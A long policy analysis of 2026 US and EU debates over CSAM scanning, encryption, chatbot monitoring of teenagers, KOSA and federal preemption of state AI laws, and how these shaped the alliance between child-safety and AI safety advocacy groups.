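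Even a correct alert may lead to a teenager rather than an abuser. EPIC cited research in which more than 19% of adolescents said they had sent a sexually explicit message or picture, and noted that 23 states prosecute teenagers under laws against child sexual abuse material.

### The STOP CSAM Act

American law requires online services to report apparent CSAM when they know about it, but doesn't require them to look for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes them to the police. The STOP CSAM Act, sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, wouldn't require scanning either, but it would let victims sue services and app stores that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host abuse material or aid child exploitation.

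*The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that the act would let a victim choose a fixed $300,000 instead of proving the size of the loss, and that Section 230 would not protect the company. Other parts of the act are less contentious. Thorn supports the requirements for more detailed reports to NCMEC, annual transparency reports from large platforms and stronger privacy for child witnesses.

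Most of the argument concerns the word "recklessly". A person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial risk and disregard it. PACT, an anti-trafficking charity, compares this to drunk driving, where the driver may not intend to hurt anyone but ignores a known danger. The End OSEAC Coalition, whose members include NCMEC, Thorn and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), points out that toy and mattress manufacturers are liable when their products harm children. It objects that platforms are immune even when they know they host CSAM.

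The coalition also wrote that each of the more than 21 million reports NCMEC received in 2025 represents a real child. That is an overstatement, because the figure counts reports of suspected material, not children. But the argument about liability doesn't depend on the number. The comparison with a drunk driver seems fair if a company ignores repeated reports about a public account.

The comparison is weaker for an encrypted messaging service. Its managers know that some of their millions of users will send abuse material, but they can't tell which ones. If a court treated that general knowledge as awareness of a substantial risk, the service could be reckless simply by operating.

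The bill would bar courts from holding a company liable solely because it uses end-to-end encryption, lacks the means to decrypt messages or declines to weaken its encryption. However, a victim's lawyer could still use those facts as evidence of motive or intent. In *Civil Rights Organizations Oppose the Inclusion of a “Reckless” Standard* (2025), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the ACLU called the protection "so narrow as to be meaningless", because a lawyer would only have to add other evidence, however weak. EPIC had earlier given anonymous accounts as an example of a feature that lawyers might cite alongside encryption.

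A company accused of hosting the material could also defend itself by proving that it couldn't remove the material without compromising encryption. EFF replies that the company would still have to pay for a lawsuit, which a small competitor to Meta or Google might not be able to afford. It also expects victims' lawyers to argue that a company is reckless if it doesn't use client-side scanning. Judges could reject that argument if they agree with EFF that client-side scanning weakens encryption, because the bill then protects a company that refuses to install it. That protection may not apply if they accept the supporters' claim that encryption remains intact.

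One compromise would be to limit the bill to intentional or knowing conduct, as a version from the previous Congress did. The ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee wrote that this would target bad actors without endangering encrypted services. The bill's supporters have a reason to resist this limit, since a company that can't read its users' messages will seldom know what they contain. They could still accept a knowledge standard for private messages and keep recklessness for public posts.

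EPIC raised another objection that should also worry child-safety groups. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, and American courts have accepted evidence from companies' scans because the companies scan voluntarily. If the threat of lawsuits left a company no real choice but to scan, a defendant could argue that it had searched his files on the government's behalf without a warrant, and the prosecution might lose its evidence. Prosecutors could reply that the bill imposes no duty to scan, an argument they don't have to make now.

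The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2025. A year later, amid wider negotiations over child safety and preemption, Durbin and Charles Grassley filed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Axios reported in *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. Hawley's office announced on 14 July, in *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the bill was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the committee in charge offers together. PACT complained that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, was blocking the bill's inclusion, reportedly because of the recklessness standard.

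Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Durbin, who retires in January, was still urging Congress in November to pass the defence bill. The House version doesn't contain the new right to sue, and the two chambers had not published their negotiated text by 5 December. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) expected a vote in the week beginning 7 December.

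### "Chat control" in Europe and the British power to order scanning

The first of two European Union measures nicknamed "chat control" is a temporary exception to privacy law that lets messaging and webmail services voluntarily scan for abuse material. It expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it, and national governments then moved to revive it. On 9 July, Parliament voted 314 to 276 against the revived rules, according to Breyer's *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026), but the rules survived because rejecting them required a larger majority. They now run until April 2028 and exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

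The second is a permanent regulation that the European Commission proposed in 2022. It included detection orders, which would force a service to scan. National governments dropped mandatory detection orders from their position in 2025 (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*), but the Commission and Parliament did not. Talks on 29 June 2026 ended in deadlock over mandatory scanning (Kiorri and Yilmaz, *Is the EU's 'Chat Control' the end of private messaging in Europe?*, 2026). Another round on 29 September also ended without a deal. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against scanning, credited pressure from civil society and accused governments of trying to legalise mass scanning permanently (Breyer, *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, 2026).

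Thorn and ECPAT, an international network against child sexual exploitation, have supported the permanent regulation. Kiorri and Yilmaz wrote that supporters cite more than 20 million reports of suspected abuse in 2024. The best case for the temporary exception is that it lets services use fingerprint matching. Without the exception, European privacy law could stop a company from looking even for copies of a photograph that analysts have already confirmed as abuse.

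European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, objects to companies such as Microsoft and Meta scanning everyone's messages under a "temporary" law from 2021. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), it blamed the failure to extend that law on governments and the Commission, which it said had refused to compromise on safeguards. Signal has said it would leave the EU rather than comply with a scanning requirement. EDRi's greatest remaining worry in February was that the permanent law would make age verification mandatory for all private messaging (EDRi, *Chat Control is in the final stretch*, 2026). A European deal without compulsory scanning could therefore still require the identity checks that civil-liberties groups oppose.

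Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM, including in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. Ofcom must first obtain a report from an expert, and the technology must meet accuracy standards that ministers approve. Ofcom was still consulting on those standards in early 2025. Ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible, but the act doesn't exempt encrypted services.

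The children's charity NSPCC supported the British power because abusers use private messages to groom children and share images. The Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, opposed it as a threat to everyone's private communications. The accuracy standards will matter a great deal, because even a limit of one false alert per thousand lawful messages would permit the million false alerts in the earlier example.

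### What changes when the conversation is with a chatbot?

Child-safety and civil-liberties groups disagree about what chatbot companies should look for in conversations and whom they should tell. Unlike Signal, which can't see its users' messages, a typical chatbot company has to process a child's words on its computers to produce a reply, so there is no end-to-end encryption to break.

The CHATBOT Act would let parents with a family account see the whole record of a teenager's conversations. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 are narrower. Parents can't routinely read a teenager's conversations, but the company may alert them if its software detects signs of acute distress and a human reviewer agrees. Alerts expose much less of what a teenager writes than full access does, but they rely on a classifier and may be mistaken.

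False alerts are less of a problem here than in message scanning, because suicidal conversations are much more common than the illegal messages in the earlier example. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier with the same error rates as before would correctly flag 1,350 of those 1,500 and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people, so more than half its alerts would be correct.

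Child-safety groups can also argue that companies often already have the warning signs. The parents of Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI over his suicide at 16, allege that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegation is true, respect for his privacy is a poor explanation for why the company did so little in response.

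But an accurate alert can still go to the wrong person. A teenager may be in distress because of her parents, or may have told the chatbot that she is gay and fears their reaction. EPIC warned that reports to the police could similarly expose LGBT teenagers to stigma or violence at home. A referral to a crisis service, which California's SB 243 requires, carries less of this risk because the teenager decides whether to call.

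OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a conversation to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. This distinction is sensible, but people about to attack someone are probably much rarer than suicidal people, so false alerts are again a serious problem. A novelist's plans for a fictional murder may resemble a real threat, and a visit from the police would harm the novelist more than an unnecessary helpline number would.

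### Have AI safety groups taken a side?

FLI, Encode, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI are not among the more than 80 organisations that signed the End OSEAC Coalition's letter supporting the STOP CSAM Act. Common Sense Media and Fairplay did not sign either. These organisations may consider the bill outside their work, but critics cannot cite the letter as evidence that FLI or Encode wants companies to scan private messages.

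The AI safety groups are open to criticism on this issue because of partners such as NCOSE, which signed the letter for the STOP CSAM Act and several joint letters against preemption. A civil-liberties group might reasonably worry that an alliance that makes NCOSE more influential on preemption will also help it on scanning. That worry concerns the alliance's side effects, not anything the AI safety groups have requested.

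ARI and Encode did take a position on chatbots when they endorsed the CHATBOT Act, which includes parental access to conversations. AI safety advocates may also have their own reasons for wanting companies to monitor chatbots. A company that wants to stop people from using its model to build a biological weapon has to detect their requests, and its detection software will sometimes flag a biology student.

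## Did the 2026 offer to trade preemption for child-safety laws split the allies?

In June 2026, two senators tried to attach the STOP CSAM Act to the defence bill. That month, the White House was also discussing a larger bargain with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had abandoned the moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier. Congress would preempt some state AI laws, and in return the administration would support the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own voice and likeness.

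Many child-safety groups had campaigned for KOSA for years, but nothing in the package, as Blackburn's office described it, dealt with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The offer therefore gave child-safety groups a reason to accept preemption that their AI safety partners didn't have.

Blackburn had tried a similar trade in March, with a discussion draft that IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* describes as combining KOSA and NO FAKES with preemption. Within days, the White House released its own framework, which asked Congress to protect children and override "cumbersome" state AI laws. Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, suggested that a legislative victory and an endorsement from Trump would each help her there.

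### How much would the states have lost?

Blackburn's office told Politico that the package was not "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" and would only stop states from legislating on "the same subject matter". *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (Politico, 2026) gives the fullest account of the talks.

Subject-matter preemption overrides only state laws on the topics that a federal law covers. If Congress required app stores to verify their users' ages, Texas would lose its app-store law, even if that law protected children better. New York would keep the RAISE Act, because that law covers the safety of the most advanced models. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* pointed out that this approach would be a major change from proposals to stop states from regulating AI development at all.

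Whoever drafts a law can define its subject as broadly as they want. If KOSA's subject is the safety of children online, it would preempt a state chatbot law, but it would not if its subject is only the design of social media platforms.

The White House seems to have preferred the broader reading. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported that officials presented child-safety groups with five points, one on KOSA, two on preemption, and two on app stores and app developers. The preemption points covered state laws that conflicted with the new federal ones, all state protections on social media (including age verification and parental consent), and state versions of the GUARD Act.

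That is hard to reconcile with Blackburn's description, because the package did not include the federal GUARD Act. Under the White House's list, New York could have lost the ban on companion chatbots for minors that its legislators passed that month, without Congress replacing it.

### Who was at the meetings?

On 8 June, White House officials met representatives of American Principles Project, NCOSE, the Ethics and Public Policy Center (a conservative think tank) and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (which supports survivors of sexual violence). The officials included Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council. The chief of staff and the first lady also sent staff.

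Officials separately met technology companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. A White House official told Politico that the meetings were "pre-decisional", that nobody had agreed to anything and that the administration had no position on the proposals.

The four groups invited did not include Common Sense Media or Fairplay, which had helped lead the opposition to the 2025 moratorium, or any AI safety organisation. A mother who had lost her child to suicide told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House hadn't included bereaved parents in its conversations. The officials were mostly talking to conservative child-safety groups, whose support might win over Republicans but would do less to attract the Democrats whose votes the package needed in the Senate.

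### Why did American Principles Project favour a deal?

In the spring, Jon Schweppe, a senior adviser at American Principles Project, had called the case for a moratorium "fairly sound" because, in his view, the United States was in a race with China, California should not control AI policy, and fifty sets of rules would burden new companies. But he believed voters also wanted protection for children. The White House framework offered both, and he thought passing it with age verification would do more for children than over a decade of earlier work.

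His conditions were age verification on pornography websites through the SCREEN Act, age verification in app stores through the App Store Accountability Act, and some protection for children who use chatbots. He did not ask for rules on the most advanced models.

The framework recommended "age assurance requirements (such as parental attestation)", which Schweppe called a federal age verification law. That was a generous reading, because parental attestation can mean no more than a parent stating a child's age, without a document or a face scan. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, retweeted Schweppe's interpretation, but the retweet did not bind anyone drafting a bill.

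He also cited a poll, commissioned by his own organisation, in which 81% of voters supported the SCREEN Act and 83% the App Store Accountability Act. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* cites the institute's own poll, conducted with YouGov, in which Americans opposed AI preemption by three to one. Neither result measures how people would feel about getting age verification and preemption together.

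### Why were other child-safety groups uneasy?

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that the wording on preemption would "make or break the deal" and that he would oppose any bill that preempted more than it protected. An unnamed conservative advocate told Politico that preemption was a normal part of the constitutional order, but that trading a child-safety bill for anything broader was not. The advocate also worried about blocking "some future action that we need on the state level".

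That last concern is strong because technology changes faster than Congress legislates. Few legislators were thinking about companion chatbots when senators first introduced KOSA in 2022. If Congress had preempted all state laws on children's online safety then, states could not have passed their chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026.

Even Schweppe reported that the groups at the meeting thought the proposal would override most state laws protecting children from technology. He said they would accept this only if strong federal rules on the same topics replaced those laws. They asked the White House to add the GUARD Act or some other regulation of children's chatbot use, and he thought officials were receptive.

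Child-safety groups wanted the GUARD Act, which requires age verification, because states might lose their own chatbot laws. The bargain would have worsened the dispute with civil-liberties groups, since the White House might have had to offer more federal age checks in exchange for overriding more state laws.

### Why did Meta drop its opposition to KOSA?

Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on 16 June, according to a Fight for the Future statement quoted in a digital-rights activist's blog post, *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. The Senate's KOSA would give Meta a duty of care, which companies usually resist because it exposes them to lawsuits. Meta evidently thought the rest of the package made up for that risk.

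Mitchell reported two reasons. Preemption would spare Meta from following different rules in different states, and the App Store Accountability Act could move some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. If an app store tells Instagram that a user is 14, Meta does not have to find that out itself, and it can blame the store if the answer is wrong. Meta lobbied for the act, and Apple and Google opposed it, largely because of this shift in responsibility.

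One advocate who had worked on KOSA was alarmed by Meta's change of mind and told Mitchell that a version Meta could accept was probably "a KOSA that I wouldn't want". Fight for the Future, which opposed KOSA, noted that Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest already supported it and said Meta's support exposed the hypocrisy of a bill that promised accountability.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that KOSA is weak, because a company can accept a duty that will cost it money if it gets something more valuable in the same bill. Meta's position does suggest that it put a high value on preemption and the app-store law, so child-safety groups had reason to ask how much protection they were giving up.

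### What did civil-liberties and free-market groups object to?

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned that the bills together would "fundamentally change the internet as we know it", according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). FIRE argued that KOSA would let the Federal Trade Commission hold platforms responsible for lawful speech and that age verification would effectively end anonymous internet use.

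The deal had little appeal for civil-liberties groups, which opposed preemption and in many cases also opposed KOSA and age verification. It would have removed some state age-check laws they disliked, but only by imposing federal ones nationwide.

Free-market groups liked the preemption but objected to the bills offered in exchange. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, published by the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Loesel (2026) urged the administration to reject the deal. He objected that the App Store Accountability Act treats all apps alike, so adults would have to prove their age even to download a weather or Bible app. He also expected the NO FAKES Act to make platforms delete satire and memes before checking whether they were lawful, leaving users to pay to get lawful posts restored.

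ITIF wanted Congress to pass preemption separately. In its *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), Ash Johnson warned that combining the issues could sabotage the debate on each. A week later, a coalition of policy organisations opposed the combination in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026).

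The offer divided supporters of preemption before it divided opponents. Family groups such as American Principles Project wanted age verification, but free-market groups thought it was too much to concede in exchange for preemption. Meta favored the app-store law that Apple and Google opposed.

### How could the offer have worked as a wedge?

A wedge gives one ally enough of what it wants that it stops fighting for the other. The table shows what each camp could have expected from the package. Narrow preemption means overriding state laws only on subjects the package covered, while broad preemption means overriding most state AI laws.

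| Camp | Possible gain | Loss under narrow preemption | Further loss under broad preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | A duty of care for platforms; age verification in app stores | Stricter state laws on the same subjects | State chatbot laws, unless Congress added a federal one |
| AI safety advocates | Nothing on catastrophic risk | Little at first, but their allies would have less reason to oppose the next preemption bill | State laws on advanced models, such as New York's RAISE Act |
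| Civil-liberties groups | Relief from some state age-check laws | Age checks across the whole country | State laws on AI, privacy and discrimination |

The narrow version would have done AI safety advocates little immediate harm. The package did not cover safety plans or audits for advanced models, so state laws on those subjects would have stayed in force. Cochrane was talking about children, but his condition that Congress preempt no more than it protects would also have preserved these laws.

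The greater danger to AI safety advocates was that child-safety groups might give them less help in a later fight over preemption. Once Congress had passed KOSA and federal age verification, child-safety groups would have achieved their main federal goals. If Congress had then proposed to override only state laws on catastrophic risk, those groups might have signed a letter of protest, but they would have had less reason to spend money or send bereaved parents to Washington.

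American Principles Project is the clearest example of a group that a deal without rules for advanced AI could have satisfied, since Schweppe's conditions don't mention such rules. The same kind of deal could also have met NCOSE's published demands. NCOSE's *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026) called for a duty of care and for states to keep their power to protect children. Both demands concern only children, although NCOSE did sign the mid-2026 letter against the Great American AI Act.

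The Institute for Family Studies would have been harder to win over. By Cochrane's test, it could have accepted a federal law that did not cover advanced AI only if states could still regulate advanced AI themselves.

### Where did the AI safety groups stand?

AI safety groups' responses to the two earlier proposals are the best guide to how they would have judged the June package. In *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) attacked the March framework for recommending a ban on state AI laws while urging Congress not to create new "open-ended" liability for harm to children. ARI predicted "open season on the American public".

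ARI was much more favorable to Blackburn's version. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office in April, lists ARI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Institute for Family Studies and ParentsSOS among the bill's supporters, but not FLI. ARI's president, Brad Carson, praised "a rulebook that puts people first". Sunny Gandhi of Encode said Blackburn was one of the few lawmakers who took AI's national security stakes seriously enough. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called the provisions on model evaluation and accountability a strong starting point for negotiation.

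These organisations had campaigned against preemption for a year, yet they supported a draft meant to replace state laws with a national standard. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because AI safety groups, like Schweppe, appeared willing to discuss preemption if they got something for it. The draft would have made the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent and provided for collecting reports of serious incidents, including cases of people losing control of an AI system. The AI Policy Network, another supporter, said it would also have strengthened the Energy Department's ability to test the most advanced systems.

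ARI and Encode's support for Blackburn's draft also complicates their position on age checks. The draft includes the GUARD Act, and another endorser, the Digital Progress Institute, praised it for that. Neither ARI nor Encode is on Senator Hawley's list of GUARD Act supporters, neither Carson's nor Gandhi's statement mentioned age verification, and supporting a discussion draft does not commit an organisation to every clause. A civil-liberties group could still point out that they praised a package containing a measure it regards as a threat to anonymity.

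By June, Blackburn's office was describing a package built around KOSA, NO FAKES and age verification, and no longer mentioned the testing and incident reports that had attracted AI safety groups in April. If the package had dropped those provisions, only the child-safety groups were still being offered much of what they had liked in her draft.

### The House passes the KIDS Act

The House moved ahead with its own bill, the KIDS Act, before Blackburn could turn the package into one that both chambers might pass. The House bill combined about a dozen measures, including parental controls for games, messaging and chatbots, and a House version of KOSA.

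The two versions of KOSA differ in what companies must do. The Senate version would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) quotes an industry source who found the House standard more familiar and the duty of care less tested.

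If a platform's endless scrolling kept a depressed 14-year-old awake until three in the morning, a regulator could ask under the Senate bill whether the company took reasonable care when it designed the feature. The House version of KOSA might not list this harm, although another part of the package would give parents some control over compulsive features.

The bill's treatment of state laws changed before the vote. On 10 June, two days after attending the White House meeting, NCOSE asked the House to reject the KIDS Act because it would restrict the states, and noted that 44 attorneys general also opposed it. Later that month, the committee's leaders, the Republican Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Frank Pallone, agreed on a version that would let states pass stricter laws, which Pallone called "a floor, not the ceiling". Subject-matter preemption, by contrast, would override any state law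 on the same topic, however strict.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted against the bill despite the new wording, citing the New York attorney general's concerns about preemption, according to *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the final text also dropped a clause stating that the bill did not require companies to weaken security tools such as encryption. That would have worried civil-liberties groups already fighting over scanning.

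The House passed the bill by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, using a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill needed 256 votes, so it passed with only 11 to spare.

Child-safety groups split over this bill much more visibly than over Blackburn's. Fifteen children's and medical organisations supported it in a letter to the committee's leaders. NCOSE opposed it even after the compromise on state laws. On the day of the vote, NCOSE hosted a briefing where the law professor Mary Graw Leary argued that the bill would shield companies from lawsuits. Blackburn and her Democratic co-author, Richard Blumenthal, called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a statement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

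Civil-liberties groups also opposed the KIDS Act, but for different reasons than NCOSE, which thought it required too little of companies. FIRE objected that it gave officials "unprecedented power" over the design of the internet. Jenna Leventoff of the ACLU thought the House version of KOSA would lead platforms to take down much less information than the Senate version would, but she wasn't sure it avoided the constitutional problem.

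### The Senate deals with children first

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA on 5 August (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It also approved the CHATBOT Act, the SCREEN Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. In *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, Law360 expected a clash with the House, whose package several senators had called "toothless".

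EFF opposed all four bills, but McKinney (2026), in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, welcomed the committee's decision to consider them separately. The decision also weakened the June bargain, because child-safety groups had less reason to accept preemption if senators could approve KOSA without overriding state AI laws. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, had cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

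### The September draft offers something to the other ally

In September the bargaining turned to catastrophic risk. A researcher resigning from Anthropic had warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the warning had jolted some lawmakers. Her sources thought a bill by Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

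The senators had not published the bill's text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays reporting by Courtney Rozen of Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. They said developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

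The September offer was almost the reverse of the June one. In June, Congress would have accepted preemption in exchange for a duty of care for social media platforms, which child-safety groups wanted. The September offer instead included a duty of care for AI developers, which would have given AI safety advocates a stronger federal rule than any of the state disclosure laws they had helped to pass. If the preemption had covered state chatbot laws, the child-safety groups would have been the ones who lost out.

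Without a text, nobody outside the talks could tell how far preemption would reach. AI safety advocates also had state laws to lose. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* noted that California had just enacted two more, one providing for independent organisations to assess the risks of advanced models and another creating a register of AI auditors. A federal duty of care might be worth more than both laws, but only if Congress gave a regulator the power and staff to enforce it.

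The talks soon ran into trouble. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described senators as divided over how far the bill should go. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a modest one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

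### After the midterm elections

When Congress returned in November, supporters of the STOP CSAM Act still hoped to pass it as part of the defence bill. Mollenkamp reported that the act's sponsors, Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, had just introduced another bill to stop companies from forcing cases about harm to minors online into private arbitration. Without that second bill, people with a new right to sue might get only a confidential hearing.

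Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. It passed the Senate in January, but the House had still not taken it up when campaigners held a press conference on 17 November. The delay suggests that child-safety bills can stall even when they are separated from preemption and have support from both parties.

Blackburn's June package never came to a vote as a whole, so no child-safety group had to choose between KOSA and its AI safety partners. The groups disagreed about how much preemption they could accept. But American Principles Project, which was the most eager for a deal, had never objected much to preemption itself, and the others mostly insisted on limits that would also have protected state laws on advanced AI. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

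Calling this loyalty would be too generous, because their stated reasons concerned children and the White House had asked them to give up many of their own state laws. A harder test of the alliance would be an offer that combined KOSA and the GUARD Act with preemption like the FRONTIER Act's, which spares state laws protecting minors.

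## What does the alliance gain and cost AI safety advocates?

The child-safety groups did not leave the alliance over the bargains of 2026, but nobody had yet offered them everything they wanted. AI safety advocates still have to judge how valuable these partners are. The advocates have few voters of their own and need allies in both parties, but each ally brings positions that other potential allies dislike.

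### What has the alliance brought?

The clearest benefit is public attention. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the tech sector. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, told Transformer that concern for children had made safety "a conversation in AI", where people had previously talked about racing China. Child-safety campaigners also have a record of getting restrictions enforced. In an online discussion among AI safety advocates, one participant pointed out that companies restrict image generators more tightly than text generators, and credited child-safety campaigners for the difference.

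Weiss preferred the original version of California's AB 1064, which would have required AI developers to have their products audited for safety before children used them. He compared this to testing a car seat. To run such audits, a state needs staff who can examine a model and the power to keep an unsafe one off the market. Legislators could later use both to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, although an auditor who can tell whether a chatbot flirts with a 13-year-old may know nothing about pathogens. California also set no precedent, because legislators weakened the bill and Newsom vetoed the weaker version.

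Liability might carry over more easily. If courts treat a chatbot as a defective product when it encourages a teenager's suicide, its maker will find it harder to deny liability when a model helps someone carry out an attack. Some parents already want protection for adults too. Andrews reported that Matthew Raine, whose son Adam died, told senators he didn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way one had talked to Adam. But Megan Garcia settled out of court with the companies she sued, according to Combs in *Protect what's human*, so her case won't produce a ruling that binds other courts.

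The alliance has also led some Republicans to listen to AI safety advocates. In 2026 legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills that covered both catastrophic risk and harm to minors, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest AI companies to publish and follow public safety and child protection plans, and to report safety incidents (Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*). When the White House pressed Utah to drop the bill, 50 Republican state lawmakers protested in a letter to Trump that mentioned risks at leading AI laboratories as well as young people. So some Republicans will defend a bill on advanced AI against their own president, at least when it also covers children.

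This support has produced few laws. HB 286 died, and Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes a Utah child-safety advocate who blamed the White House's intervention. In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up DeSantis's AI bill of rights after the state senate passed it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who sponsored Texas's AI law, said the disagreement was partly about whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do". For legislators reluctant to regulate hypothetical risks, a section on children may draw some attention to a bill without making its section on catastrophic risk any more convincing.

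The defeat of the 2025 moratorium is still the largest gain. Encode AI reported that Senator Blackburn shared the coalition's letter on the day it appeared and cited the abuse of high-school students with AI-generated sexual images. The letter alone did not keep her opposed to the moratorium, since she reached her compromise with Cruz two days later, but its arguments gave her a reason to oppose it again. At the time, states were just beginning to write the laws on advanced AI that the moratorium would have blocked. New York's legislators had passed the RAISE Act, and a Republican in Michigan had proposed audits and whistleblower protections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

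In June 2026 ARI again had the support of state politicians when it released a letter from more than 200 lawmakers in 42 states opposing the Great American AI Act. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that the lawmakers' examples of laws at risk included measures on models trained on child abuse content.

### What do studies of unlikely coalitions suggest?

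Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines how advocates for poor Americans lobbied in the years before the welfare reform of 1996. Phinney found that they made up for having little money by working with very different partners, which let them pool resources and give legislators information. They also chose their partners issue by issue. Anti-abortion groups joined liberals against the "family cap", which denied extra benefits when a mother on welfare had another child, because they feared it would lead to more abortions. The two sides could work together without agreeing about abortion, as Encode and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) can without agreeing about pornography.

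The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz tested a related idea using the public positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He reports in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. The advantage of a varied coalition grew when the two parties shared control of the government. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and treat varied support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages.

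By this measure, a letter from Encode, a Christian family group and a trade union is more useful than one from a hundred technology charities. But Lorenz studied how bills get through committee, whereas the alliance's main success was getting a provision removed from a bill that was about to pass. His result is also a correlation, and varied groups may support a bill because it already looks likely to advance.

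*Special interest groups bipartisan in Congress, scholar finds* (2009), however, describes a study of more than 17,000 bills, which found that interest-group support did little to help bills pass. The two findings are compatible, because a committee can approve a bill that then dies. The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act both cleared committee in 2026, but neither has become law.

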